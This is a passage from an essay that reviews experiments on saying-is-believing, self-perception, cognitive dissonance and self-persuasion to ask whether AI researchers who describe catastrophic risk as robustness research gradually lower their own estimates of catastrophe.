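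Outsiders can also earn writers' trust. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017), in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, had Germans write to Turkish readers, whose views normally did not affect what the writers remembered. The writers' memories did shift toward the reader's view when the person described was also Turkish, so that the reader could claim to know more about him, and when three Turkish readers all held the same opinion. In earlier experiments, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2013), in *Adjusting shared reality*, found that an outsider's view influenced the writer's memory if the outsider personally told the writer that the message had worked, but not if the experimenter did. The effect disappeared when the researchers told writers that their message had gone by mistake to someone other than the person they had addressed, even if the accidental reader came from the writer's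 own group.

Whether speakers like their audience also matters. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, an experiment on wanting to get along, only participants with a desirable partner tuned their message to that partner, and only their later recall was biased toward what they had said.

Audience size complicates the claim about reframing. In a 2007 experiment that Echterhoff and colleagues describe, a single listener's opinion had no effect unless the participant wrote a message, as in 1978. But when three listeners agreed, participants' recall leaned towards the listeners' opinion without any message. If the same holds for researchers, someone whose colleagues all think catastrophe is far-fetched may come to think so without ever writing the word "robustness". That change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary deference, and changing the vocabulary would do little to prevent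 it.

*How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) used a procedure closer to public writing. In it, 57 Japanese students emailed descriptions of a laptop to six people who had already judged it good or poor. The students tuned their messages to the group's opinion when they saw the six as one coherent group and trusted its judgement. Tuning then shifted their own impressions of the laptop, so the effect extends to opinions of things as well as memories of people. Researchers may not always see a conference's reviewers as one coherent group, but they probably did in 2014, when they felt that there were things one couldn't say.

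### How long it lasts, and how solid the evidence is

The fourth premise requires the changes to last and accumulate, and the experiments offer little evidence that they do. They usually test recall about ten minutes after the message. The two-week result from 1978 gives the claim some support, but a more recent study counts against it.

Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, asked 151 Columbia students to describe a man called James twice, once to somebody who liked him and once to somebody who didn't. The students tuned each message to its listener. The experimenter then told them that only one listener had recognised James. Recall averaged 0.66 when that was the listener who liked him and -0.01 when it was the other. The difference was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about a third of the 2005 figure, and the messages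 didn't account for it.

When 109 of the students recalled the essay again a week later, the difference had disappeared. A sample of that size would miss an effect as large as the first day's about four times in ten, so this doesn't prove that the bias in their memories was gone. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that the bias might have lasted if the students had kept up a relationship with the listener. Researchers do keep seeing the same colleagues, often at the same conferences, so one would expect their drift to last longer than a student's, though no experiment has shown that it does.

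*The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) compared typed messages with conversation, using 70 students in Tianjin. In conversation, the listener was an actor who could nod or frown but not speak. Students' recall was biased toward the listener's attitude in both settings. The bias was larger in conversation when the listener liked the person described, and larger after typing when the listener disliked him. The biases were much larger than in Cologne. In conversation with a listener who liked him, students' recall was also more favourable than their description had been, which is odd if the description caused the bias. Shared reality, as measured by questionnaire, did not explain the difference between typing and talking. The study is evidence that the effect exists outside Germany and America, but I would not rely on its effect sizes.

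There seems to be no meta-analysis of all the experiments, though the 2008 paper combined its own and found that trust in the listener predicted the lean, while accuracy of memory did not. There also seems to be no preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Higgins or Echterhoff took part in most of the work, usually with about 16 students in each condition. Groups that small give unstable estimates and can easily miss a modest effect, so a "vanished" lean may only have shrunk. Some laboratories also drop participants who suspect a trick, and Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 of 187. The effect is probably real, since independent teams in Japan and China have also found it, but its usual size is uncertain.

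### What this predicts for AI researchers

Based on the experiments, whether people who write about catastrophic risk as robustness come to think catastrophe less likely should depend on what they think of their readers.

A researcher who respects the reviewers, thinks they understand neural networks better than most people do, and sees paper after paper accepted should come to believe the risk is lower. Acceptance works like the news that Armin has identified Michael, and the reviewers are knowledgeable and familiar. The prediction is stronger if the researcher sees extinction as mainly a question about how neural networks behave, because reviewers then count as experts on it. A researcher who thinks the reviewers have never seriously considered extinction has no more reason to adopt their view than to adopt a verdict on biofuel from an expert on something else.

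A researcher who merely placates reviewers should keep his private beliefs. He writes "distributional shift" to get papers accepted, much as the paid students praised Michael, and privately thinks the readers are wrong. But he may find this attitude hard to maintain for eight years. Reviewers write helpful comments, some become collaborators, and each acceptance is a small success. In Cologne, success raised trust even in a listener whom students had initially doubted. A researcher who begins by placating the field could therefore come to respect it, and his private beliefs would then no longer be protected from change.

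The experiments also predict that a researcher's beliefs will not drift if reviewers keep turning down their mild papers, much as there was no drift among students whose listener had failed. By contrast, most accounts of social pressure imply that rejected researchers would conform more.

The same reasoning applies to researchers who speak mainly to alarmed audiences. In Cologne, speaking to a listener who disliked the target made people's recall more negative by about as much as speaking to one who liked him made it more positive. Someone who writes for a forum of worried colleagues, trusts them and gets an appreciative response should therefore become more worried about AI. If all the readers agree, reading the forum without posting might have the same effect. The two directions may be unequal, since in Echterhoff's 2008 study people were more willing to share the view of a listener who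 liked the target than of one who disliked him. But liking a person is a poor stand-in for being calm about AI, so this is weak evidence that alarmed audiences have less influence.

Many researchers write for both audiences, for example by publishing a conference paper and then a forum post about the same work. The study with two listeners suggests that their views will move towards those of whichever group seems to understand them. The experiment with misdirected messages suggests that a shift dependent on a relationship can end when the relationship does. A researcher who moves from a sceptical department to a safety organisation might therefore return to an earlier estimate of AI risk within months, without any new evidence. Observing these patterns in practice would require a way to separate what researchers believe from how they present it.

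The subject of the message is a problem for all of these predictions. Students who described Michael expressed a view of Michael, but the robustness abstract about the delivery agent doesn't mention catastrophe, so it may not give its author any view of catastrophe to adopt. According to Echterhoff and colleagues, two people share a reality only if their attitudes concern the same thing. At most, then, the abstract should change how its author remembers the delivery agent. The wrong deliveries might come to seem like a fault that developers can fix. To reach a lower estimate of catastrophe, the author would also have to reason from many such memories to the larger danger. That step seems plausible to me, but none of the experiments includes it.

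### The students had no view to lose

The main obstacle is that the participants had never heard of Michael. As Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge, participants had formed no impression of him when they learned the listener's attitude, so the experiments are about how people form a view with someone else's help. A person who already holds a view may respond differently when others disagree with it, perhaps by looking for support or preparing a defence.

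Researchers who reframe their work are almost by definition in the second situation, since the first premise assumes that they already have a private estimate. A doctoral student who has never thought about extinction is much more like the Cologne students, and mild vocabulary might well shape that student's views. But that student would be forming a first opinion, and the claim is about researchers lowering an estimate they already have.

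Psychologists who study the effect have treated this as an open problem. *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a project description from FOR 2812, a research group on memory at Ruhr University Bochum, proposes to examine speakers' own earlier judgements "for the first time". The researchers expected that people who were confident in those judgements would share less reality with a listener and show a weaker effect. They planned to build up confidence by having people think the matter over, tell an earlier audience what they thought, or hear a group of others confirm it. A later journal article, *Audience tuning effects on communicators’ memory* (Wagner and Echterhoff, 2025), focuses on the speaker's initial judgement. Even so, a researcher may have held a view on AI for a decade, far longer than the few minutes a student has held a first judgement of a stranger.

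The objection is weakest for researchers who know that they are guessing. In one experiment that Echterhoff and colleagues review, students received false feedback on a test of social judgement. Those who heard that they had done badly, and so doubted their ability to read people, tuned their messages more and showed the effect, while the confident students didn't show it. The chance of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain, and Hinton, who has thought about it more than most, has called his own figure a wild guess. A researcher who holds a view that loosely might be nearly as open to an audience's influence as someone with no view.

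There is also some evidence that the order of events matters less than one might think. Students showed the effect even when they learned the listener's attitude only after reading about the target. They must have formed some impression while reading, though presumably a faint one, since the essay was designed to be ambiguous.

The best reply to this objection is that researchers keep meeting new material. Someone who settled on an estimate of 30% in 2018 has since seen hundreds of experiments, most of them as open to interpretation as Michael's boat trip. If a trusted, sceptical readership shapes how the researcher describes each one, the evidence behind the estimate could change while the estimate stays the same until the researcher next works it out afresh. However, someone who already expects a catastrophe won't read about a new failure as neutrally as a student reads about a stranger,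 and that expectation works against the readers' influence.

If confidence does protect people, the order in which a researcher meets the two audiences matters. Someone who spent years arguing about extinction with worried friends, gave a probability and heard them agree would have had all three treatments the Bochum group planned for building confidence. That person should be able to write robustness papers for a long time without their beliefs changing much. Someone who privately arrived at 30% after reading one book, told nobody, and then joined a sceptical laboratory should be much easier to influence.

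## Self-perception: inferring one's beliefs from one's own words

The students who described Michael were forming an opinion of a stranger, but people may also have to infer their own attitudes. The psychologist Daryl Bem doubted that looking inward always tells people much. In 1967, and at greater length in 1972, he proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do, and in what circumstances, and drawing the conclusion an observer would draw. A man asked whether his wife likes brown bread may reason that she must, because she is always eating it, and he may work out his own tastes the same way. A researcher who wonders how worried they are about AI may likewise judge partly from their own behavior.

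Bem argued that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour to the extent that their internal cues, meaning what they can feel or remember about the attitude, are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Someone who strongly dislikes brown bread, for example, knows this without considering how often they eat it. Greenwald (1975) quotes the phrase from a 1970 paper by Bem and Keith McConnell, and Bem used it again in 1972.

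Sivacek (1978), in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, attributed a stronger view to Bem, in which people have no direct knowledge of their inner states and must always infer them. The claim about reframing needs only the conditional version, in which people infer their beliefs from their behavior when they are unsure of them. If a researcher is unsure how likely a catastrophe is and has written only robustness papers for years, those papers may be the researcher's best available evidence of their own view.

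### When a reviewer demands the wording

An observer who sees a man eating brown bread in a prison canteen learns little about his tastes. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this discounting. The more plausible one cause of an action is, the less we can infer from the action about any other cause, even when the action is our own. Researchers who write "distributional shift" because reviewers reject papers about extinction can explain their wording without supposing that they find extinction unlikely. If they recognize this pressure from reviewers, their wording should therefore not lead them to infer that they hold a milder belief.

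A 1963 experiment with toys illustrates how much the strength of the pressure matters. Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith forbade small children to play with a toy they liked, threatening some mildly and others severely. The children left the toy alone, and those who had heard only the mild threat later tended to like it less. This is closer to the case of the robustness abstract than most experiments are, because it concerns something people refrained from doing. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, uses the experiment to introduce self-perception, on the reasoning that a child with no strong reason for leaving a toy alone may conclude that it isn't much fun. (Aronson and Carlsmith themselves explained the result by cognitive dissonance.) By the same reasoning, a researcher who avoids mentioning extinction because colleagues would mildly disapprove might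 conclude that it never seemed very important, while one who avoids it because it would end their career learns nothing about their beliefs from the silence.

Wood (1982), in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, tested how an outside reason to argue for a view affects people who already have an opinion. Students first rated their view of environmental preservation on a 15-point scale and spent two minutes listing specific times they had acted on the issue. A week or two later, Wood asked 90 of them to present arguments for preservation to two people on campus. Half learned that they would get $5, which stayed on the table in front of them. The students rated their opinion again after agreeing but before presenting any arguments.

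Among students who had listed few past actions, those who saw the money ended up about 1.5 points less favourable to preservation than those who got no offer. They also gave less weight to their own belief when explaining why they had agreed. Among students who had listed many actions, the difference was 0.01 points, apparently because they consulted that record and ignored the $5.

Wood's experiment is good evidence for discounting, but it is poor evidence that speaking up strengthens a belief, because the students began with an average of 14 out of 15 and had almost no room to become more favourable. The overall average fell to 12.8. Discounting may also affect researchers who speak to alarmed audiences. A grant from a safety charity is also an outside reason for speaking, so a new researcher who takes one to write about extinction may conclude that some of their concern is just part of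 the job.

An outside reason for writing something probably doesn't completely stop people from inferring their beliefs from it. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for and against Fidel Castro. Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error* reports that readers thought the writer's real attitude matched the essay "even when told the author had no choice". If people infer their own attitudes the way they infer other people's, as Bem supposed, researchers may underrate the reviewers' influence on their own papers. But researchers know about things that Jones and Harris's readers didn't, such as a paragraph on extinction that they cut before submitting, so they should make the mistake less often.

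Whether researchers notice the pressure on their wording also matters. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on a person explained the behaviour by inner motives, while those who concentrated on the situation explained it by outer ones. A doctoral student whose supervisor has just crossed out a sentence on human extinction will almost certainly notice the situation. Eight years later, the same researcher no longer writes such sentences, so there are no deletions to make the pressure noticeable.

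Safety research has become respectable, but someone who wrote about robustness under pressure in 2015 may still do so from habit in 2026. With the pressure gone, the habit looks to them like a preference. If they are unsure of their view, Bem's self-perception theory therefore predicts that their beliefs will drift more now than when the field was hostile.

### Changing "on occasion" to "frequently"

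In 1975 Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway published the experiment that most closely resembles a change of vocabulary. They gave students a list of statements about religious behaviour and asked which were true of them. Some students read statements that used "on occasion" for pro-religious behaviour and "frequently" for anti-religious behaviour. Others read the same statements with the two phrases swapped.

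Almost anyone can truthfully say they do a common thing on occasion, but few can say they do it frequently. Students who read the favourable statements with "on occasion" therefore reported more religious acts of their own. When Salancik and Conway then asked how religious they were, these students rated themselves as more religious than the others did. Salancik and Conway had assigned the wording at random, so the groups' religious histories should have been similar.

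One could write such a questionnaire for AI researchers. At a machine-learning conference, many people would tick "I have on occasion worried about human extinction", far fewer would tick "I frequently worry about human extinction", and a researcher who had just left the second statement blank might feel fairly calm. The mechanism is relevant to reframing because it works with true statements. Neither group of students lied or argued for anything, and neither does a researcher who signs the robustness abstract about the delivery agent, but what they have just put on record is a different selection of true statements.

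Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin (1981) used a similar method on environmental attitudes, but first measured how consistent each person's attitude was. They compared people's overall feeling about being an environmentalist with what they believed would follow from being one. Someone who felt warmly about it and expected good results had a well-integrated attitude, while someone who felt warmly but expected mostly nuisance had a poorly integrated one. The wording of the statements changed how people with poorly integrated attitudes judged themselves afterwards, but had little effect on people with well-integrated attitudes, as Bem's condition implies.

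Later research on green behaviour suggests the same. Lacasse (2016), in *Don't be satisfied, identify*, cites Chaiken and Baldwin and several newer studies in which people who thought they had acted in environmentally friendly ways also saw themselves as more environmentally minded. But where researchers only asked people about their past behaviour, the causation could run in either direction, since committed environmentalists have more green actions to remember.

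The question-wording experiments provide limited evidence about beliefs on catastrophic risk, partly because the students may have changed their answers without changing their attitudes. In a review of how people answer attitude questions, Schwarz and Bohner describe respondents as first working out what the question means and then searching memory for something relevant. They warn that small changes of wording, format or order can have a "profound impact" on the answers people report. Students who had just ticked a dozen religious acts would recall those acts first, but an hour later they might recall different things. Salancik and Conway's method could not distinguish a new attitude from an answer that lasted only as long as the session.

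The other is that the students were judging themselves. A student can decide that she is fairly religious without raising her estimate of the probability that God exists. In the same way, a researcher might look over ten years of robustness papers, conclude "I'm not really one of the extinction people", and still put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. The third premise is true only if the judgement about oneself also changes that estimate. This seems quite likely when the estimate is a gut feeling, because the researcher then has little to base it on except how worried they feel. It seems much less likely when the researcher works the number out.

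### Statements a person already finds acceptable

On any subject, a person accepts a range of positions as reasonable, including some they wouldn't choose, and rejects others. Somebody who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% might find anything from 10% to 50% reasonable and 0.1% absurd. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that self-perception explains why people's attitudes change after they endorse a position they find acceptable, and that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against what one thinks, explains it when they endorse a position they reject.

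To test this, Fazio and colleagues had people commit to endorsing a position in either their range of acceptance or their range of rejection. Some had a real choice about doing so and others had little. The researchers gave some of those with a choice something in the surroundings to blame for any tension they felt. If discomfort causes the change, people who blame the surroundings for it should have no need to alter their attitude. When the position was in the range of rejection, the attitudes of people who could blame the surroundings matched those of people with little choice. When it was in the range of acceptance, their attitudes still changed. Something other than discomfort must have moved them, and inference from their own behaviour is an obvious candidate.

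Psychologists have disputed this division as part of a longer debate over whether self-perception can explain the classic experiments in which people argue against their own views. Greenwald thought no experiment would decisively settle that debate. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1979) replied to one challenge in *On the relationship of data to theory*, arguing that neither self-perception nor cognitive dissonance alone could account for the existing results.

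On this account, a researcher who believes in catastrophic risk can still find "this is robustness research" well within the range of acceptable statements. The researcher would say it to a worried friend without embarrassment, so writing it should cause no discomfort. If writing it changes the researcher's belief at all, self-perception is a likelier cause than discomfort. Other sentences that mainstream readers might welcome may fall outside that range. The table sorts three invented examples for a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and considers estimates from 10% to 50% reasonable.

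| Sentence | Where it falls | Likely cause of any change |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent failed on unfamiliar inputs." | Acceptable, and takes no position on catastrophe | Self-perception, if anything |
| "Loss of control is a fairly remote prospect." | Near the lower edge of the acceptable range | Self-perception |
| "Extinction from AI is science fiction." | Rejected | Cognitive dissonance |

The sentence about loss of control should lower the researcher's estimate more than the one about the agent. In the 1977 experiment, psychologists measured people's attitudes on the same subject as the positions they had endorsed. The sentence about the agent doesn't mention catastrophe, so a researcher could infer a view of catastrophe from it only by noticing the omission, which is weak evidence even to an outside observer. A paper's introduction is more likely to contain something a researcher could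 take as their own view, because that is where researchers say what matters and what doesn't.

The range of estimates a researcher finds acceptable may also move. A researcher whose estimate falls from 30% to 20% after several years of calling loss of control "remote" may come to find 5% reasonable, though they would once have rejected it. They can then write a milder sentence without discomfort. If this happened often enough, the shifts would add up, as the fourth premise requires. No experiment seems to have run long enough to test this.

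### A newcomer and a veteran

Suppose a doctoral student reads two essays about AI risk, finds them disturbing, and joins a lab where the subject never comes up. Over two years she publishes three robustness papers. Nobody told her to leave out extinction, which wasn't relevant to the papers. Then an old friend asks whether she is worried that AI will kill everyone. She has no settled estimate and barely remembers the essays, but she knows she has spent two years on image classifiers and written nothing about extinction. She says "Not especially" and, when pressed for a number, offers 5%. Two years earlier she might have said 20%, with as little confidence.

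She fits Bem's description, so changing her circumstances should change her estimate, even if she weighs no evidence about AI. If her supervisor had cut her paragraph on catastrophe, she would have had an outside reason for her silence and might still say 20%. If she had joined a safety group and posted on an alarmed forum for two years, the same inference would have raised her estimate, perhaps to 40%.

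The veteran has argued about catastrophe since 2012 and has estimated its probability. He thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will build systems that can out-plan people, a 60% chance that such systems will want things their makers didn't intend, and a 60% chance that nobody stops them in time. Together, these give about 29%. When the friend asks him, he goes through these steps without mentioning his fifteen robustness papers. His internal cues are strong, so by Bem's condition he doesn't need to infer his belief from his behaviour.

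Wood's other experiment suggests that he would also resist argument better. She had 65 students read an interview in which a fictional biology student argued against current efforts to preserve the environment. Students who had listed many past actions came up with an average of 2.62 counterarguments, compared with 1.43 for the rest, and their opinions ended between one and two points closer to their original position. But past actions protected people more reliably than the number of beliefs they could list, so the result is less reassuring for a veteran who relies mainly on a worked-out argument. Wood suggested that beliefs might matter more on topics such as tax reform, where people have few chances to act. Catastrophic AI risk may be such a topic, though a veteran who once turned down a job over it has at least one past action to recall.

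His last figure, the 60%, is the weakest. He can defend the other two at length, but whether anyone will stop a dangerous system in time is a guess about people, and his gut feeling about it may come from years of writing that developers can test for such faults and fix them. If that figure gradually falls to 30%, the product falls to about 14%, and he would feel that he had only recalculated.

In Chaiken and Baldwin's experiment, people whose feelings matched their beliefs resisted the influence of wording. Long experience doesn't guarantee that match. A veteran who puts the risk at 29% but feels perfectly calm about it has feelings that don't fit the belief, and could be as easy to sway as a newcomer.

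### Results that would count against the theory

Unlike shared reality theory, Bem's theory predicts that a writer's reasons for choosing the words should matter even when the writer trusts the reader. The saying-is-believing experiments gave mixed evidence on this. Students paid to tune their messages didn't drift, but feeling pressured barely reduced the drift among the others. If researchers who say they write under pressure drifted as much as those who write freely, self-perception would be a poor explanation of the drift, and trust in the audience would be a better one.

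On Bem's account, reminding people of their earlier opinion should also protect them from drift, because it strengthens the internal cue. A researcher who reread their own 2018 notes on extinction before each paper should drift less than a colleague who didn't. Greenwald pointed out that dissonance theory implies the reverse, because a reminder makes the inconsistency harder to ignore. The two theories differ most clearly when the researcher rejects the statement. If a reminder had no effect for the robustness abstract, which the researcher accepts, Bem's prediction would have failed.

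The broadest version of self-perception theory has been challenged. Bem treated attitudes largely as explanations that people give for their past behaviour. In *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations*, Fazio recalls that researchers responded by showing that, under certain conditions, people's stated attitudes strongly predict their later behaviour. Some attitudes therefore exist before the behaviour, and how far the theory applies to AI researchers depends on how many of them already hold an attitude about extinction.

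Nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the religion or environment experiments. Both come from an era of small samples, so the size of their effects is uncertain. The best modern tests of a related idea concern smiling. In 1988 Fritz Strack and two colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen in their teeth, which forces a smile without their noticing. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and found almost no difference. In 2022 Nicholas Coles and colleagues tested 3,878 people in 19 countries and found that deliberately posing or copying a smile made people a little happier, but the results with the pen were unclear. This pattern fits Bem's theory, since people are unlikely to infer happiness from a smile they don't know they are making. However, those who posed on purpose could also have guessed what the experimenters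 hoped to hear.

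## Cognitive dissonance and arguing oneself into a view

Bem offered self-perception as a rival to cognitive dissonance, the theory that Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger held that people try to end the discomfort of contradicting themselves, and they can usually do so in several ways. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of Paul, who eats meat even though it conflicts with his values. Paul could give up meat or convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

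A researcher who takes extinction from AI seriously but keeps writing papers that don't mention it seems to have Paul's problem. The researcher could start mentioning extinction, which may get some papers rejected, or could come to think it less likely, which carries no such risk. People who predict that mild wording will moderate researchers' beliefs probably often have cognitive dissonance in mind, whether or not they know the term.

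### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, asked what happens to people's private opinion when someone gets them to say the opposite. Irving Janis and Bert King had already found that people made to improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with moved towards it, and moved further than people who only listened. Festinger and Carlsmith wanted to know how payment would affect this change. Some psychologists expected a larger payment to produce a larger change, because they thought that rewards strengthen opinions much as they strengthen habits. Festinger's theory implies that a larger payment produces a smaller change.

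Students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull work, such as repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable and exciting. A control group did only the dull work. Later the students rated how enjoyable the work had been, on a scale from -5 to +5. The control group averaged -0.45 and the students paid $20 to lie averaged about the same, at -0.05, while those paid $1 averaged +1.35.

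On Festinger's theory, 20 dollars was reason enough in 1959 to tell a stranger a small lie, so the students who received it had little discomfort to get rid of. A student who lied for one dollar had no such excuse and couldn't take the lie back. The easiest thing left to change was the student's opinion of the spools. (Bem's theory explains the same result without any discomfort.)

Festinger's and Bem's theories both predict that people are less likely to change their private opinions when they have a good excuse for what they say publicly. Researchers who can say "I write this way because it gets me a hearing" should therefore keep their private estimates of AI risk, while those who couldn't say why they never mention extinction may lower theirs.

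### Why free choice was supposed to matter

Other explanations for the payment results soon appeared, and by the late 1960s experimenters were varying whether participants had a choice, since having none is also an excuse. In the usual version, students write a short essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some of them to write it and reminds the others that they are free to refuse, though nearly everyone agrees. Students who agreed freely can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more discomfort than those who were told to write, and end up more favourable to higher fees. Psychologists call the method induced compliance, and for decades most of them regarded free choice as essential to the effect.

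Reviews that pooled the earlier experiments estimated the effect at d = 0.81 and d = 0.51, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Some individual studies reported much larger effects. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had 30 students write about banning alcohol on campus and found d = 2.40, with ten students in each condition. An effect that large would be obvious to a casual observer, and psychology experiments seldom find one.

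### The test in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the 1983 experiment with improvements and many more participants. Reviewers approved the design and analysis plan before any data came in. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis covered 3,822 of them. Most of those excluded were leaving the university or had guessed the purpose of the study.

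The topic was a rise in tuition fees at nearly all the laboratories, and classes at 6 a.m. at the Tehran laboratory. Most students had rated the policy in an online survey about two weeks earlier, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In the laboratory they read that a university committee was considering the policy and wanted arguments from students. The experimenter told one group to write arguments in favour. The experimenter gave a second group the same task but said it was "completely up to you", and these students signed a form confirming that they understood. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees. Everyone had at most five minutes to write, and then rated the policy again.

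| Group | How free they felt to refuse | View before | View after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

All ratings are on scales from 1 to 9, and the last column includes only students who answered both times. The reminder made students feel freer, by about two points. Festinger's successors had treated it as the cause of opinion change, but it had no detectable effect on students' opinion of the policy. The two groups that argued for the policy, each with well over a thousand students, ended up within 0.06 points of each other (d = -0.03).

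Students who argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26), and the gap was similar when the analysis excluded those who had ignored the instructions. Since the students who wrote about other topics also became more favourable, by 0.47 points, arguing for higher fees accounts for only about half a point on the nine-point scale. Part of the 0.47 may have come from students who first marked 1, the lowest answer, and could only move up. On average, students went from very strongly opposing higher fees to opposing them slightly less strongly.

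Vaidis and colleagues also asked the students how uncomfortable and how conflicted they had felt while writing. Those who argued for the policy reported more of both than those who wrote about other topics, whether or not they could refuse. This roughly fits Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency and said less about choice. In the Association for Psychological Science's press summary, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis". But among students who argued for the policy freely, the more uncomfortable or conflicted ones ended up less favourable to it, the reverse of what one would expect if discomfort pushed people to change their opinion. The students reported their feelings after rating the policy, though, so those who had already changed their minds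 may have felt better by then.

### The critics and the reply

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, longtime dissonance researchers, thought the study had missed a real effect. Their main objection was that students who had to write the essay still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, at 4.44. If those students felt fairly free, they may have felt the same discomfort as the others, which would make the two groups' results similar. They also suggested that students might have blamed their tension on masks and the pandemic, that the essays were too long, and that a filler task at the start might have made the essay seem unimportant.

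Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory even though the students without a choice had felt even freer. If students blamed the pandemic for their tension, that should have wiped out the effect of the essay as well, and it didn't. Sleegers and colleagues also pointed out that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes, so an effect that a short filler task can remove would hardly ever occur outside a laboratory.

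The more damaging part of the reply was Sleegers and colleagues' review of 104 earlier studies that had used the essay method. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, but an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (d = 0.43) requires about 86. The largest had 70, and none was preregistered. Studies this small find an effect only when chance exaggerates it, and those that find nothing tend to stay unpublished, so a long record of large effects isn't much evidence. Sleegers and colleagues thought that one of dissonance theory's main experimental methods does not reliably work, but they didn't think they had disproved the theory.

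Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the replication data. They looked at how free each student had felt, ignoring which group the experimenter had put them in. Students who had argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom, as dissonance theory predicts.

This is the best remaining evidence that choice matters, but it is only a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggested that students with strong opinions might both feel less free when writing against them and be harder to move, in which case the feeling of freedom would not cause the change in opinion. Students also rated their freedom after rating the policy, so those who had just given a milder answer may have looked back on the essay as more voluntary. And when the experimenters raised the feeling of freedom by two points, opinions did not change correspondingly.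 Supporters of the reanalysis would have to explain why the feeling of freedom matters when it arises on its own but not when an experimenter induces it.

### Changing one's mind by thinking up reasons

The half-point shift could also have happened without dissonance, because a student who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them quite good. Vaidis and colleagues cite research in which people changed their attitudes after producing arguments on instruction, particularly when the arguments came easily. This account also fits Janis and King's speakers well, since they moved further than their listeners.

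Dissonance requires a conflict between what researchers say and what they think, and a good excuse should reduce it. Thinking up reasons requires neither conflict nor discomfort, so it can also affect researchers who already agree with the position, and an excuse doesn't prevent the effect. Croyle and Cooper's control group argued for an opinion they already held. Vaidis and colleagues replaced that task with the neutral essay, partly because writing in favour of one's own view may strengthen it.

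The experimenters did not think their study could decide between the explanations, though they noted that only dissonance accounts for the students' feeling of conflict. But writing for a position one dislikes is uncomfortable, and the discomfort may be a by-product rather than what changes the opinion. Students who were ordered to write and students who wrote willingly shifted equally, which is easier to explain if the arguments persuaded them.

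Sometimes people move toward a view before they have argued for it. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele had people take an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) recounts that people who knew they would have a chance to earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it before they had tried to persuade anyone. A researcher who prepares to reassure a sceptical committee might therefore become a little less worried even if the meeting never happens.

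### Debaters who drew a side at random

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people believe a position because they argue for it or argue for it because they believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, addressed this by studying international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Their study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions at four tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. After learning the motion and their side, debaters have 15 minutes to prepare a case without looking anything up, then debate for about an hour.

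The researchers asked debaters three kinds of question just before the debate and again after it. The first kind concerned facts that would help one side's case. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, debaters gave the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey had seen more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. The second kind measured confidence, as the probability that their side of the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. Their own debate didn't count, so a high opinion of their own skill could not raise this figure. Finally, debaters divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

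The researchers paid for accurate probabilities. A debater who gave a statement a probability of r had a 1 - (1 - r)² chance of winning a cash prize if it was true and a 1 - r² chance if it was false. Someone who gave 70%, for example, had a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it wasn't. Under this rule debaters do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe.

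After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion already gave facts that helped their case a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did, although the groups had been identical at the start of the tournament. They were also about 6 points more confident in the case. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sides' answers to the charity question did not differ reliably before the debate and differed slightly after it.

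The gap between two opposed sides overstates how far either one moved. The researchers compared the debaters with the judges, who knew the motions but had no side, and concluded that the two sides had moved about equally, which means each moved by roughly three and a half points.

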